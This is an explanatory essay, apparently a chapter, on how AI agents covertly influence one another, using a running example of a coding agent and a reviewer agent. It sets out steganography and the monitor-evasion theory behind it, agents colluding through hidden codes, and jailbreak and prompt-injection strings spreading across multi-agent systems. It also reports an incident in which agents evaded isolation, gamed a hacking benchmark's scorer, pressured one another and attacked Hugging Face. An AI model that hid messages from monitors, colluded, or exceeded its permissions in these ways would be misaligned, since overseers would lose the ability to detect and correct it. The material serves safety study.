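Developers can build codes that people can check. In a study by teams in Brussels and Namur, agents that started with no vocabulary invented words to describe 37 datasets, on subjects as different as wine chemistry and planets outside the solar system. Each word was linked to a typical example in the underlying data, so people could work out what it meant (reported by 张, 2026, in *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系*). The shorthand in a coding pipeline has no such link unless somebody builds one. Without it, the engineer would have to rely on the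 agents' own explanations of what they meant.

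## Can agents hide influence in text that looks ordinary?

An engineer who sees a private code in the log can ask about it because it looks odd, but steganography hides the message in ordinary-looking text, so the engineer may see nothing odd. For example, the coding agent could write an accurate, unremarkable summary of its changes that also contains a hidden instruction for the reviewing agent to approve the login page.

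In theory, a language model can hide a message so well that nobody could detect it from the text alone. But the same theory implies that such a message can't influence a reviewer that doesn't know how to read it. So the practical question is mostly whether two agents can come to share an encoding scheme without anyone noticing.

### What "undetectable" means

A reader can rarely tell from one sentence whether a sender is hiding something, because an honest sender might have written the same words. Better evidence comes from how often the sender writes each possible message.

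In 1998 Christian Cachin used this idea to define how secure a hiding scheme is. Let C(x) be the probability of message x when the sender writes normally, and S(x) its probability when the sender is hiding something. Cachin's measure, D, is the average of log C(x) − log S(x) over normal messages. This is the KL divergence, which the evil-twins study used to compare prompts.

If D is zero, each message is equally likely with or without hidden content, so no test on the text can do better than guessing. Some test can do better when D is above zero, but a monitor that never accuses an honest sender must still miss at least a fraction e^(−D) of the messages with hidden content.

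Suppose the coder normally starts its summaries with "Fixed" 90 percent of the time and "Resolved" 10 percent. If it starts using each word half the time to send signals, D is about 0.37 nats, so the monitor misses at least 69 percent of single messages. But divergence adds up over independent messages, so after 20 summaries it reaches 7.4 nats and the minimum miss rate falls to 0.06 percent. By then the engineer could notice the change just by counting, because "Resolved" would have appeared about 10 times instead of 2.

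If the coder had always used the two words equally often, the same signals would leave D at zero, as long as they looked like coin flips. Encrypting the signals can make them look that way.

A computer can calculate a language model's exact probabilities, and in 2023 Schroeder de Witt and colleagues published a scheme that uses them to hide messages with zero statistical divergence from the model's ordinary output. A person hiding a message in a letter can't be sure of achieving this, because nobody knows the exact probabilities of human writing. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such perfectly secure schemes from ones that are safe only against a monitor with limited computing power.

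Both guarantees cover only the text. The engineer could still find the program that did the hiding, or try logging in with an expired password.

### How much ordinary text can carry

A choice between two equally likely wordings carries one bit of information, so a 128-bit encryption key would take 128 such choices. If the coder made ten of these choices in each summary, it could pass on the whole key in 13 summaries.

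Uneven choices carry less. The most that a choice can carry without changing its usual proportions is its entropy:

H = −(the sum, over the options, of p × log₂ p)

For "Fixed" and "Resolved" at 90 and 10 percent, H is 0.47 bits, so the same key would take at least 273 choices.

These limits matter more for stealing secrets than for steering. To get the login page approved, the coder only has to convey one bit, "let this one through", and a single word choice would be enough if the reviewer knew where to look.

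Reid and colleagues point out that, besides word choice, agents could signal through the topics they raise or through actions such as the size and timing of an auction bid. A program that reworded every message would therefore leave some of these signals intact.

### Why both agents need to know the scheme

When D is zero, a reviewer that doesn't know the scheme is in the same position as the monitor. It receives each message exactly as often as it would from an honest coder, so the hidden content doesn't change how often the reviewer approves on average.

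The same reasoning puts a limit on optimized strings. Suppose the reviewer approves faulty login pages 10 percent of the time after the coder's normal messages, and 90 percent of the time after messages containing an optimized string. The divergence must then be at least

0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) = 1.76 nats

because the reviewer's verdict is itself a test that partly separates the two kinds of message. A string that works on an honest reviewer might look ordinary to a person, like the misspellings that *RL-ATTACK* produced, but it can't be statistically ordinary. Somebody would still have to run the right test to find it.

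So an optimized string always leaves a statistical trace, which a hidden message can avoid if the reviewer cooperates.

To cooperate, the reviewer has to know which features of the text carry the message and how to decode them. The more secure schemes also require keys, and perfectly secure ones require a one-time pad, a random list of bits that both sides hold and use only once. Public-key cryptography lets two parties communicate securely without exchanging a secret first, but they still have to use the same method.

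The coder and the reviewer could get this shared knowledge from a private conversation, a file both can read, or training. Without it, each would have to guess what the other would do.

### GPT-4 and its overseer

Motwani and colleagues argue that punishing only visible collusion gives agents a reason to hide it. Suppose an agent's score is how well it meets its goal minus a penalty for getting caught colluding. If approval of the login page is worth 1 point and the penalty is 2, an honest coder whose page is rejected scores 0, one that colludes openly to get approval scores −1, and one that colludes secretly scores 1.

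The team then tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the skills needed to hide a message. Some tests measured whether two copies of a model could settle on the same scheme without communicating. This depends on Schelling points, which are choices that stand out enough for people to pick them independently, such as meeting at the main entrance.

| What GPT-4 had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
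| Pick the same simple scheme as its copy | 56% |
| Pick the same complex scheme as its copy | 16% |
| Write code compatible with its copy's | 22% |
| Encode and decode text in Base64, a standard format | 92% |
| Encode and decode a cipher that shifts each letter | 54% |
| Coordinate through a hidden message without the overseer noticing | 26% |

GPT-4 could not do proper encryption without tools, and it did badly on the calculations required for perfectly secure schemes. Motwani and colleagues concluded that models of the time could not do advanced steganography, and that monitoring combined with standard security would probably contain the risk. But larger models did better, with GPT-4 improving greatly on its predecessors, and they warned that colluding models might gain an advantage over equally capable overseers.

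One of the paper's case studies is more troubling than the success rates. GPT-4 had insider information about a company and instructions not to share it, and it kept refusing to tell the user until it could do so in a way it believed the overseer couldn't read.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the tests that depended on arithmetic or encryption are weak evidence of what an agent can do if it can write and run a program.

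### Claude can build a scheme but struggles to match one

Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026), from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested more recent Anthropic models in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They split the risk into three questions: whether an agent can build a hidden channel, whether two agents can agree on one, and how much harm the channel could do.

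On the first part, they found that Claude Opus 4.6 could build working undetectable schemes when it had ordinary tools and was told to do so. The sample was very small because each attempt took a long time to set up and check. In the one version where Claude didn't build a scheme, its own instructions were innocent and the researchers had planted the request in a research paper for it to read.

The experiments on agreement were larger. The researchers asked Claude models of different sizes to plan a scheme for communicating with a partner they couldn't talk to. They then measured how often two randomly chosen plans would match. If n plans include m₁ that use one method, m₂ that use another and so on, the chance of a match is

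the sum, over the methods, of m(m − 1) / (n(n − 1))

So if 60 of 100 plans use one method and 40 use another, two plans will match about 52 percent of the time.

Two agents have to choose the same method and match on every setting that affects decoding. The researchers estimated the chance of a complete match by multiplying the match rates for the method and each setting. If two agents chose the same method half the time and then matched on each of five settings 60 percent of the time, they would match completely only 4 percent of the time. If they never agreed on one of the settings, they would never match completely.

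When the models had to choose undetectable schemes, they often picked the same general method and many of the same settings, but they never matched completely in any version of the test. They managed some complete matches only when the researchers allowed schemes that a monitor could in principle detect. Every version gave the models either a shared secret key or access to public keys, so they failed to agree on undetectable schemes even without having to set up keys themselves.

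Stronger models generally came closer to agreement. But Haiku, Anthropic's small model, also matched its copies surprisingly often on methods and settings. Rippin and colleagues suspect this is because Haiku has a smaller repertoire of methods.

The zeros come from samples of 100 plans, and the researchers caution that larger samples could contain some matches. The agents in this part also had no tools. Two agents that could search the web might find the same paper and copy its settings.

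Agents in a real pipeline also get more than one try. The coder and the reviewer exchange messages every day, often share files, and can tell from the reviewer's verdicts whether a signal got through. Rippin and colleagues think the risk is greatest when agents interact repeatedly and share files, which seems right. But two agents working out a scheme this way would have to make their early attempts through channels the engineer can read, and those attempts would remain in the log.

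Their ranking of harm doesn't suit the login page very well. It is based on whether the receiver learns something it isn't supposed to know, so a pipeline in which the reviewer is allowed to read everything the coder knows would count as low-risk. But the reviewer may already know that the page accepts expired passwords, and the coder only has to ask it to ignore this, which doesn't involve passing on a secret.

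### Counting cards

The Oxford blackjack experiment, which made the news in September 2026, gave two agents the private conversation that Rippin's agents lacked. The primary paper is Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, which first appeared in April. Rose was an undergraduate and a keen poker player, and got the idea from the film *21*, according to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*

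Four agents played in each of 40 blackjack games. In 20 of the games, two of them were secretly a card-counting team. One tracked the cards already dealt to work out when the remaining cards favored the players, and passed this on to its partner through casual remarks at the table. The partner was supposed to bet big when the count was high and sit out when it was low. The other two agents were honest and didn't know about the team. In the remaining 20 games, all four agents were honest.

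The researchers checked whether the hidden messages were getting through by calculating the correlation between each player's bets and the count. The correlation would be 1 if the bets and the count rose and fell in perfect proportion, and about 0 if they were unrelated.

| Player | Average correlation of bets with the count |
|---|---|
| Partner receiving the signals | 0.42 |
| Card counter | −0.03 |
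| Honest players at the same tables | −0.02 |
| Players in the honest games | −0.04 |

The average of 0.42 is about four standard errors above zero, so the messages carried real information, but unreliably. The correlation was above 0.5 in 11 of the 20 games and reached 0.95 in the best one. In the worst it was −0.88, meaning the partner mostly bet big at the wrong times. Each game had only eight hands, so luck accounts for some of this spread. The researchers read the games with low correlations and found that the agents were still trying to use their code but did it poorly.

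An AI monitor given only the conversation couldn't reliably tell games with cheating from honest ones unless it had already been given examples of that kind of cheating. Detectors that used the models' internal activity did much better at identifying collusion in blackjack. However, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) calculates that if they falsely flagged no more than 1 percent of honest groups, they would catch only 17 to 23 percent of collusion in the benchmark's less similar scenarios.

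The agents invented a different code for each game, but the researchers had told them to cheat and to hide it, and had given them an unmonitored channel in which to agree on a code before play began. Some of the coverage made the agents sound more independent than they were. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ-агенты изобрели тайный язык для карточного сговора — и обманули систему слежения*, an article on a Russian technology site, reported that they had come up with their code spontaneously, knowing that someone would be watching.

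The experiment shows that agents can use a hidden code once they have agreed on it in private, but not that they would choose to use one or could set one up while being monitored.

### When the colluders review code

The same benchmark includes a scenario similar to the login page example. One agent submitted code with a deliberate security hole, and an accomplice and two honest agents reviewed it. The honest reviewers almost always found the hole, so the plan rarely worked. In a longer pipeline, where the agents that wrote the code and the tests colluded, the honest agents after them caught the flaw about two-thirds of the time. When they missed it, it was because the reviewer trusted the tests and the deployment agent trusted the reviewer.

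The samples are small, with six versions of each scenario, and the honest agents were looking at a flaw in the code rather than a hidden message. But the results suggest that secret communication doesn't help the coder much if somebody outside the conspiracy checks the work.

The agents didn't always collude as planned, either. In a set of 50 committee votes, the researchers discarded 14 supposedly collusive runs because the two agents hadn't both voted for their assigned option or had shown no sign of coordinating.

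Agents may also approve each other's bad work without any hidden message. Rose and colleagues adapted a set-up by Shi and colleagues in which two agents had to accept or reject each other's work. A bug in the character limit stopped the agents from sending enough information for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion, and the agents' written explanations revealed it in only 2 of those rounds.

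Nobody had told these agents to collude, and the researchers don't know whether they did so deliberately or just used poor judgment. In either case, the log shows a reviewer approving work it can't check. If that happens in nearly half of all rounds, the coder may have little need for steganography.

There is also some evidence that training can produce hidden messages that no one asked for. Rose and colleagues cite *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), in which Mathew and colleagues found that simple steganography could emerge when training rewards were badly specified. Reid and colleagues mention work by Buscemi and colleagues in which GPT-4o agents playing repeated games developed the kind of signaling strategies that hidden collusion would need.

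### A love of wolves, passed on in numbers

A model may also influence another through training data rather than a message. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pass on a trait, such as an obsession with cats, to another model trained only on lists of numbers the first model had written. They called this subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) to find out how the effect works. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, which rules out the explanation that the teacher's responses mentioned the animal. Then they trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without the instruction to love the animal, and asked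 it 50 questions about its favorite animal.

In one set of runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent.

The effect was fragile and depended on LoRA, an efficient kind of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights alone and trains a small add-on to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, the add-on is the product of two thin grids. The "rank" is the length of their short side, so at rank 8 the two grids together contain 65,536 numbers. The wolf effect peaked at rank 32, had nearly gone by rank 512, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead.

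The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers did so in 12.9 percent when the researchers removed the prompt it was trained with. Another student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves 97.9 percent of the time under that prompt and 0.9 percent under Qwen's usual one.

The title may be slightly overstated. The original team found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, which they trained through a commercial service whose training method isn't public. Nief and colleagues could study only open models, and they found no effect in one of them, Llama 3.1.

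### Would reading the numbers be enough?

The reviewer normally reads the coder's messages without any change to its weights, so subliminal learning matters for these messages only if it can also happen without weight changes.

Reading the numbers probably can't give a reviewer the love of wolves. Nief and colleagues switched the trained add-on on and off at different points in the text. Most of the effect remained when the add-on was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and the effect almost vanished when it was active everywhere except at that word. So the love of wolves was stored in the add-on, and a reviewer that only reads the numbers never acquires an add-on.

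A shared starting point probably matters too. In this design, the teacher and student start out as the same model and differ only in the instruction to love an animal. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to the few places where the teacher picked a different number than the student would have. When they left those places out of the training, the effect disappeared. An unrelated student model would disagree with the teacher in many more places, for reasons that have nothing to do with wolves.

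The risk is more realistic if the company trains its reviewer on the coder's past work. This is natural, since the logs are free and full of relevant examples. Both agents may well run on the same base model. If the coder had picked up a bad habit, the reviewer might acquire it from files that contain no trace of it. The sensitivity to context would offer little protection, because pipelines tend to use the same system prompt in training and in operation.

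Checking the files first might not be enough. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. But a liking for wolves is very different from a willingness to approve expired passwords, and the company could avoid the problem by training the reviewer on code that somebody else wrote.

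## How far would such a string travel through a group of agents?

So far, the coder has sent its messages straight to the reviewer, but larger pipelines may put other agents between them. Suppose one agent condenses the coder's notes, a second combines them with the test results, and the reviewer sees only the combined version. An optimized string in the notes would have to pass through both agents intact and then still work on the reviewer.

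If each relay copies the string intact with probability 0.6, and the reviewer obeys it with probability 0.5, the chance of success is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18

These probabilities are only illustrative, but small differences in the copying probability compound quickly. With five relays instead of two, the chance falls to about 0.04. If each relay copied the message with probability 0.95, the chance after 20 relays would still be 0.18.

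A string whose effect depends on exact tokens is hard to pass on intact. An agent that copies each token correctly 97.5 percent of the time will reproduce a 20-token string perfectly only about 60 percent of the time, and summaries aren't meant to keep exact wording. An agent can rephrase a readable message such as "expired passwords are fine for this release" in many ways without changing its effect much. But Rakotonirina and colleagues found that shuffling ruined optimized strings, and that most single-token replacements did serious damage.

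An exact string is more likely to spread through a pipeline in which agents share files than one in which they share summaries. If the string is in a code comment and the agents pass along the file itself, every agent receives the same tokens.

A string that gets agents to send it to several others can keep spreading even when more copies are lost. If each agent sends it to two others and 60 percent of the copies arrive intact, each carrier produces 1.2 new carriers on average, so the string keeps spreading. If each agent sends it to only one other, that average drops to 0.6 and the string dies out.

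### Strings fade when agents retell them

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, measured this loss in simulated towns where agents chat in pairs about things like the best restaurant. One agent asks a question, the other answers using the most relevant item in its memory, and the first stores the answer. A single attacker tries to spread a wrong answer with an optimized suffix attached.

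The attack works only if an agent retrieves the poisoned item from memory and believes it. When agents restated the item at each step, its retrieval advantage had weakened by the second step and disappeared by the third. The misleading effect also weakened but was still present after six steps, probably because the false claim was in plain English.

The team tested both readable and unreadable optimized suffixes, and both lost their retrieval advantage by the third step. An agent answering a question about restaurants has no reason to repeat words that aren't part of the answer, even if they are ordinary words. So whether the effect depends on meaning or on exact wording seems to matter more than whether the suffix is readable.

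The researchers then added a second suffix, optimized to make the model repeat what it had read. With it, both effects stayed strong for all six steps. The table gives the highest share of wrong answers reached in 150 rounds of conversation, averaged over towns that differed in how many agents knew the right answer at the start.

| Town | No attacker | Ordinary suffix | Suffix that also gets itself copied |
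|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agents, all connected | 15% | 97% | 100% |
| 20 agents, all connected | 17% | 69% | 91% |
| 100 agents, all connected | 13% | 32% | 85% |
| 20 agents in a line | 13% | 21% | 44% |
| 20 agents in a star | 14% | 20% | 39% |

When the agents were arranged in a line or a star, the ordinary suffix did only slightly better than no attack. That is fairly reassuring, since many pipelines are closer to a line than to a group in which every agent exchanges messages with every other.

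The self-copying suffix is more worrying, but all the agents ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Men and colleagues also note that they designed their method for agents that use a separate program to search their memory. The coder's string would have to make every relay copy it and also change the reviewer's verdict, which is harder than doing either alone.

### Networks that forward everything

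In *Agents Under Siege*, Khan, Tan and colleagues (2025) model an attacker who can send text to one agent but wants to jailbreak another that it can't reach directly. Each link between agents carries a limited number of tokens, and some links have safety filters. The attacker chooses a route by solving a standard flow problem, getting as many tokens as possible to the target at the lowest total risk. Parts of the prompt can arrive in any order, so the researchers optimized it to work regardless of order.

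On one set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 81 percent of the time against Mistral-7B, 73 percent against Llama-2-7B and 46 percent against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 32, 2 and 0 percent for ordinary GCG prompts. Prompts optimized on Llama-2-7B worked almost as well on two other models, succeeding 74 percent of the time on Llama-2-7B, 71 percent on Mistral-7B and 68 percent on Gemma-2-9B.

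The attack succeeded about 78 percent of the time when every agent was connected to every other, and about 60 percent of the time when the agents were connected in a chain.

However, the agents in this study pass on every input unchanged, so the probability of intact copying is effectively 1. This may be why a chain weakened this attack so much less than a line weakened the ordinary suffix in the simulated towns, although the two studies used different tasks. Khan and colleagues' figures are therefore most relevant to pipelines that share files or forward whole messages.

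### Getting past a vote

A company could also have several reviewers discuss the login page and vote. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* describes an attack on such groups, called M-Spoiler, which requires a copy of only one of the agents. It optimizes a suffix while that agent debates a version of itself that keeps insisting on the right answer, so the suffix has to make the agent stick to the wrong one. The optimization gives the most weight to the first round of the debate, because an agent that starts with the right answer is unlikely to abandon it later.

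In the main test, the agents classified harmful requests as harmful or safe, and the attack succeeded if the group called them safe. The researchers optimized suffixes on Qwen2-7B, then put one Qwen2 agent in groups with different numbers of Llama 3 agents. A pair had to agree, while larger groups decided by majority.

| Agents in the group | GCG | M-Spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.9% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 54.9% | 64.6% |
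| 4 | 39.6% | 54.9% |
| 6 | 30.6% | 35.4% |
| 11 | 14.6% | 22.2% |
| 101 | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Success fell as the group grew, but the choice of models mattered at least as much as the number of agents. In pairs, M-Spoiler's success rate was 57.6 percent when Qwen2's partner was Llama 2, 20.1 percent with Mistral and 7.6 percent with Vicuna. In groups of six, it succeeded 13.7 percent of the time when all the models were different, compared with 35.4 percent for Qwen2 and five Llama 3 agents. When the attacker had no copy of either agent in a pair, the rate was 4 to 6 percent.

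Even 9.4 percent is surprisingly high for the group of 101, because one vote can't outweigh 100 others. Either the Llama 3 agents also reacted to the suffix, or the Qwen2 agent persuaded them. The agents exchanged short reasons in plain English, and in the study's example of a successful attack, the manipulated agent argued for its wrong verdict in every round. So an unreadable string could affect a whole group by making one agent keep arguing for a wrong verdict, without anybody copying the string.

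Adding reviewers doesn't help if they share the same weakness. In another test, where a third of the agents ran on the model that the attacker knew, the attack's success rate rose from 57.5 percent with 3 agents to 72.5 percent with 15. A company that runs five copies of one reviewer may get little protection from their vote.

### Readable instructions survive rewording

Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early account of "prompt infection", in which malicious prompts copy themselves from agent to agent like a computer virus. However, readable instructions can spread without being copied exactly.

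*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry lab run by seven agents. The researchers sent one agent a message designed to get the lab's robot to cause an explosion. They never sent it to the manager or to the agent that operated the robot, so the instruction usually had to spread between agents. Without defenses, the explosion happened in 23 percent of 180 runs. The rate was 50 percent with GPT-4o mini and 14 percent with GPT-4 Turbo.

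The agents mostly rewrote the instruction before passing it on. In one run, an urgent order became a plan to suspend other work, then a request to prepare the robot, and finally a piece of code. An exact string would almost certainly have been lost at the first step.

Readable instructions can lose their content too. In a run where the researchers had primed the agents to resist, a single relay turned the same kind of order into a general warning to report unusual activity.

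An instruction can become more effective when one agent relays it to another. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, planted false error reports in files and web pages. One agent would read the file or page and report the "error" to a coordinating agent, which would tell a third agent to run the attacker's code. Malicious web pages succeeded 45 to 64 percent of the time, averaged across models, and every time with some combinations of model and coordinator. Ordinary prompt injections almost never succeeded at the same task.

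The coordinator trusted the report because it came from a fellow agent. So the last agent's chance of obeying can depend on who delivers the message, although the relay calculation assumed it was fixed. In one of the team's runs, a coding agent refused to write harmful code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a warning not to run it, and another agent ran it anyway.

### Microsoft's network of agents

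In Microsoft's *Red-teaming a network of agents*, researchers tested an internal platform where more than 100 agents posted, traded and exchanged messages, each on a person's behalf. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. The researchers sent one agent a message, presented as a game, with instructions to hand over its owner's private wallet data and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice.

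The message reached all six agents in the test group, and all six complied. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. If each agent had only a 60 percent chance of forwarding the message, all six would have done so about 5 percent of the time, so the true chance was probably much higher.

A later Microsoft post says that single messages went through more than 100 agents. This seems to be a mix-up, because the test group had only six members, though the platform had more than 100 agents and the message used more than 100 calls to language models.

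In another test, the researchers told one agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" to a second agent and report back on its setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding this terse instruction, and over five messages the second agent revealed its owner's medical schedule and other private details. Nothing in the questionnaire pointed to the original sender. This is a serious problem for an engineer checking the log, even when all the text is readable, because an honest agent may have written the harmful message.

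Agents can also add to a readable claim as they spread it. When the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few others to support it, the post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents made up further evidence.

Resistance spread in much the same way. One agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

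### Mind viruses

In August 2026, there were reports of "mind viruses" spreading among AI agents. The reports were based on *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term for ideas or goals that agents pass on by openly persuading one another. Agents can also write them into files, so that they survive when the agents' working memory is cleared.

*AI Agents Can Infect Each Other*, a security blogger's summary of the work, reports that the researchers produced these messages with a simple evolutionary algorithm. They tested them on a small team sharing a coding project and on chains of agents that interacted briefly before losing their memory. Some messages that gave agents instructions survived 20 steps when they were stored in a file that defined the agent's identity. A string with a 60 percent chance of surviving each step would last 20 steps about once in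 27,000 attempts. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a string would need a 96.6 percent chance of surviving each step.

But according to the same summary, harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones, leading models were mostly less susceptible, and a message bred for one model often failed on another. *Mind Viruses* also reports that the ideas did not spread to agents explicitly warned about them.

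These messages count as optimized strings here because a search selected them for their effect on models. They were also readable, which fits the idea that meaning passes from agent to agent better than exact wording does. But the experiment was designed to study open persuasion, so it didn't compare readable strings with unreadable ones.

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) offer a partial counterexample. They used subliminal prompting, which biases a model toward a concept by giving it tokens whose meaning is unrelated to that concept. Biasing one agent this way biased the whole network of six agents in both layouts they tested. The effect weakened as it spread from agent to agent but didn't disappear.

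Subliminal prompting works through the text a model reads, without changing its weights, whereas the preference for wolves that Nief and colleagues studied was acquired only through training on another model's numbers. So an influence that a person can't see in the text can sometimes pass through an agent that relays messages. But making agents somewhat more likely to mention a concept is much easier than getting a reviewer to approve a particular login page, and a bias that weakens along a chain of agents would be a poor way to control the last one.

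### Does the coder need gibberish at all?

Some readable messages work on models even though they would hardly convince a person. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (2026), Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft had a language model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 negotiating strategies, many of them absurd. For example, an article on the mathematics of neural networks led to a strategy in which the buyer claimed that its payment software was mathematically unable to go above $3.

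The researchers tested the strategies in a simple market with one buyer and one seller. The seller valued its ten coffee beans at $4 each and the buyer valued them at $8 each, so any price in between benefited both. They counted how often the seller accepted less than $4 a bean.

| Seller | Sales at a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

When GPT-5 played both sides without these strategies, all 1,000 negotiations ended at a price that benefited both. The strategies therefore seem to have caused GPT-5's losses, but 0.5 percent seems inconsistent with the post's claim that they "consistently compromised even frontier models". That figure is an average over all the strategies, though, and a sender that kept only the successful ones might do much better.

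Huang and colleagues suspect that these strategies work because they are absurd. Safety training concentrates on tricks that people would fall for or think of trying, so models learn to resist hard bargaining and appeals to authority but get little practice with nonsense about payment software. If that is right, training has done little to prepare models for either gibberish or strange but readable English, and the English can survive a summary.

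The coder would have to give up secrecy in exchange, because the engineer could read its absurd argument for approving the login page. Somebody skimming a long log might still mistake the argument for a harmless glitch.

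## What happened when agents influenced one another outside their instructions?

OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 of its agents isolated, but in July 2026 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. By number of messages, this is the largest documented case of agents steering other agents, and they did it in English.

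Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought.

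The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to attack a piece of software through one particular weakness and retrieve hidden data, called a flag. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages.

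On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store. It could create folders there that the others could see, so it created one and used its name to ask for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using folder names as a message board.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the research paper about the test, and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. This belief spread across the board. OpenAI's scorer didn't check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags. Most of what followed, including the attack, was an attempt to get around the check they expected.

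### Assignments and discoveries

One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator.

Discoveries seem to have influenced the agents more than orders did. On July 11, after an agent confirmed that it could get data out of Hugging Face's systems, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each one's apparent reason or reasons for joining.

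| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

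The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents joined because the board had made the attack look useful for their own task, and only a quarter joined because another agent had given them a job. The board still drew them away from their assigned work, but its influence was more like a tip than manipulation.

The investigators also scored messages by how much they changed their readers' behavior. The highest-scoring message was a bundle of code that other agents could reuse, so sending peers something that works may be the most effective way for an agent to influence them.

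### Pressure to give up a task

Some agents acted against their own interests, which is better evidence of steering. Several of the group's projects needed experiments that could ruin the task of any agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to volunteer.

The recruiters usually argued that an agent that had already seen its flag was "poisoned", meaning that the scorer would supposedly disqualify it. Such an agent had nothing to lose, they said, and its experiment might save hundreds of others.

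One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent reminded it that it was poisoned and wrote "please honor commit". In its reasoning, the first agent mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness and the benefit to others mattered more. It seems to have gone ahead, though the investigators couldn't confirm this.

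A second agent had a very large budget left and worried about wasting it. Other agents told it to make the sacrifice now, and it agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were probably close to zero anyway. A third agent volunteered for a risky test after a peer urged it to. It announced what it was about to do but never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the test.

Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes this pressure as "very human", and a person would recognize all of it. The agents appealed to promises, to the good of the group and to the idea that the volunteer had little to lose. That last appeal relied on the false belief about the scorer, so an overseer reading the board could have undermined it with a one-sentence correction.

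### "GO"

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearest case of an agent dropping its objections. An agent was going to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but paused after reasoning that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission, reasoning "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", and continued.

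The other agent had no authority to permit anything, but agents on the board had begun using words like GO, HOLD and VETO to manage their shared work, and often obeyed them. Unlike an optimized string, "GO" influenced the agent through its meaning, although it had far more effect than a peer's opinion should have.

The agent might have run the code even without the message, and nobody can rerun the moment to check. It was already inclined to do so and may have used the message as an excuse.

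OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes their habit of contacting other agents by improvised means came from this training. The same training might explain why agents so readily followed orders from unfamiliar agents, but the investigators didn't examine that.

The agents paid more attention to who sent an order than to whether the sender had the authority to give it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. A signature could show which agent sent an order, but that agent still had no authority over the others. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

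### The agents that refused

Some agents read the board and declined to join the attack. One called it "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't." Another agent refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept using stolen credentials.

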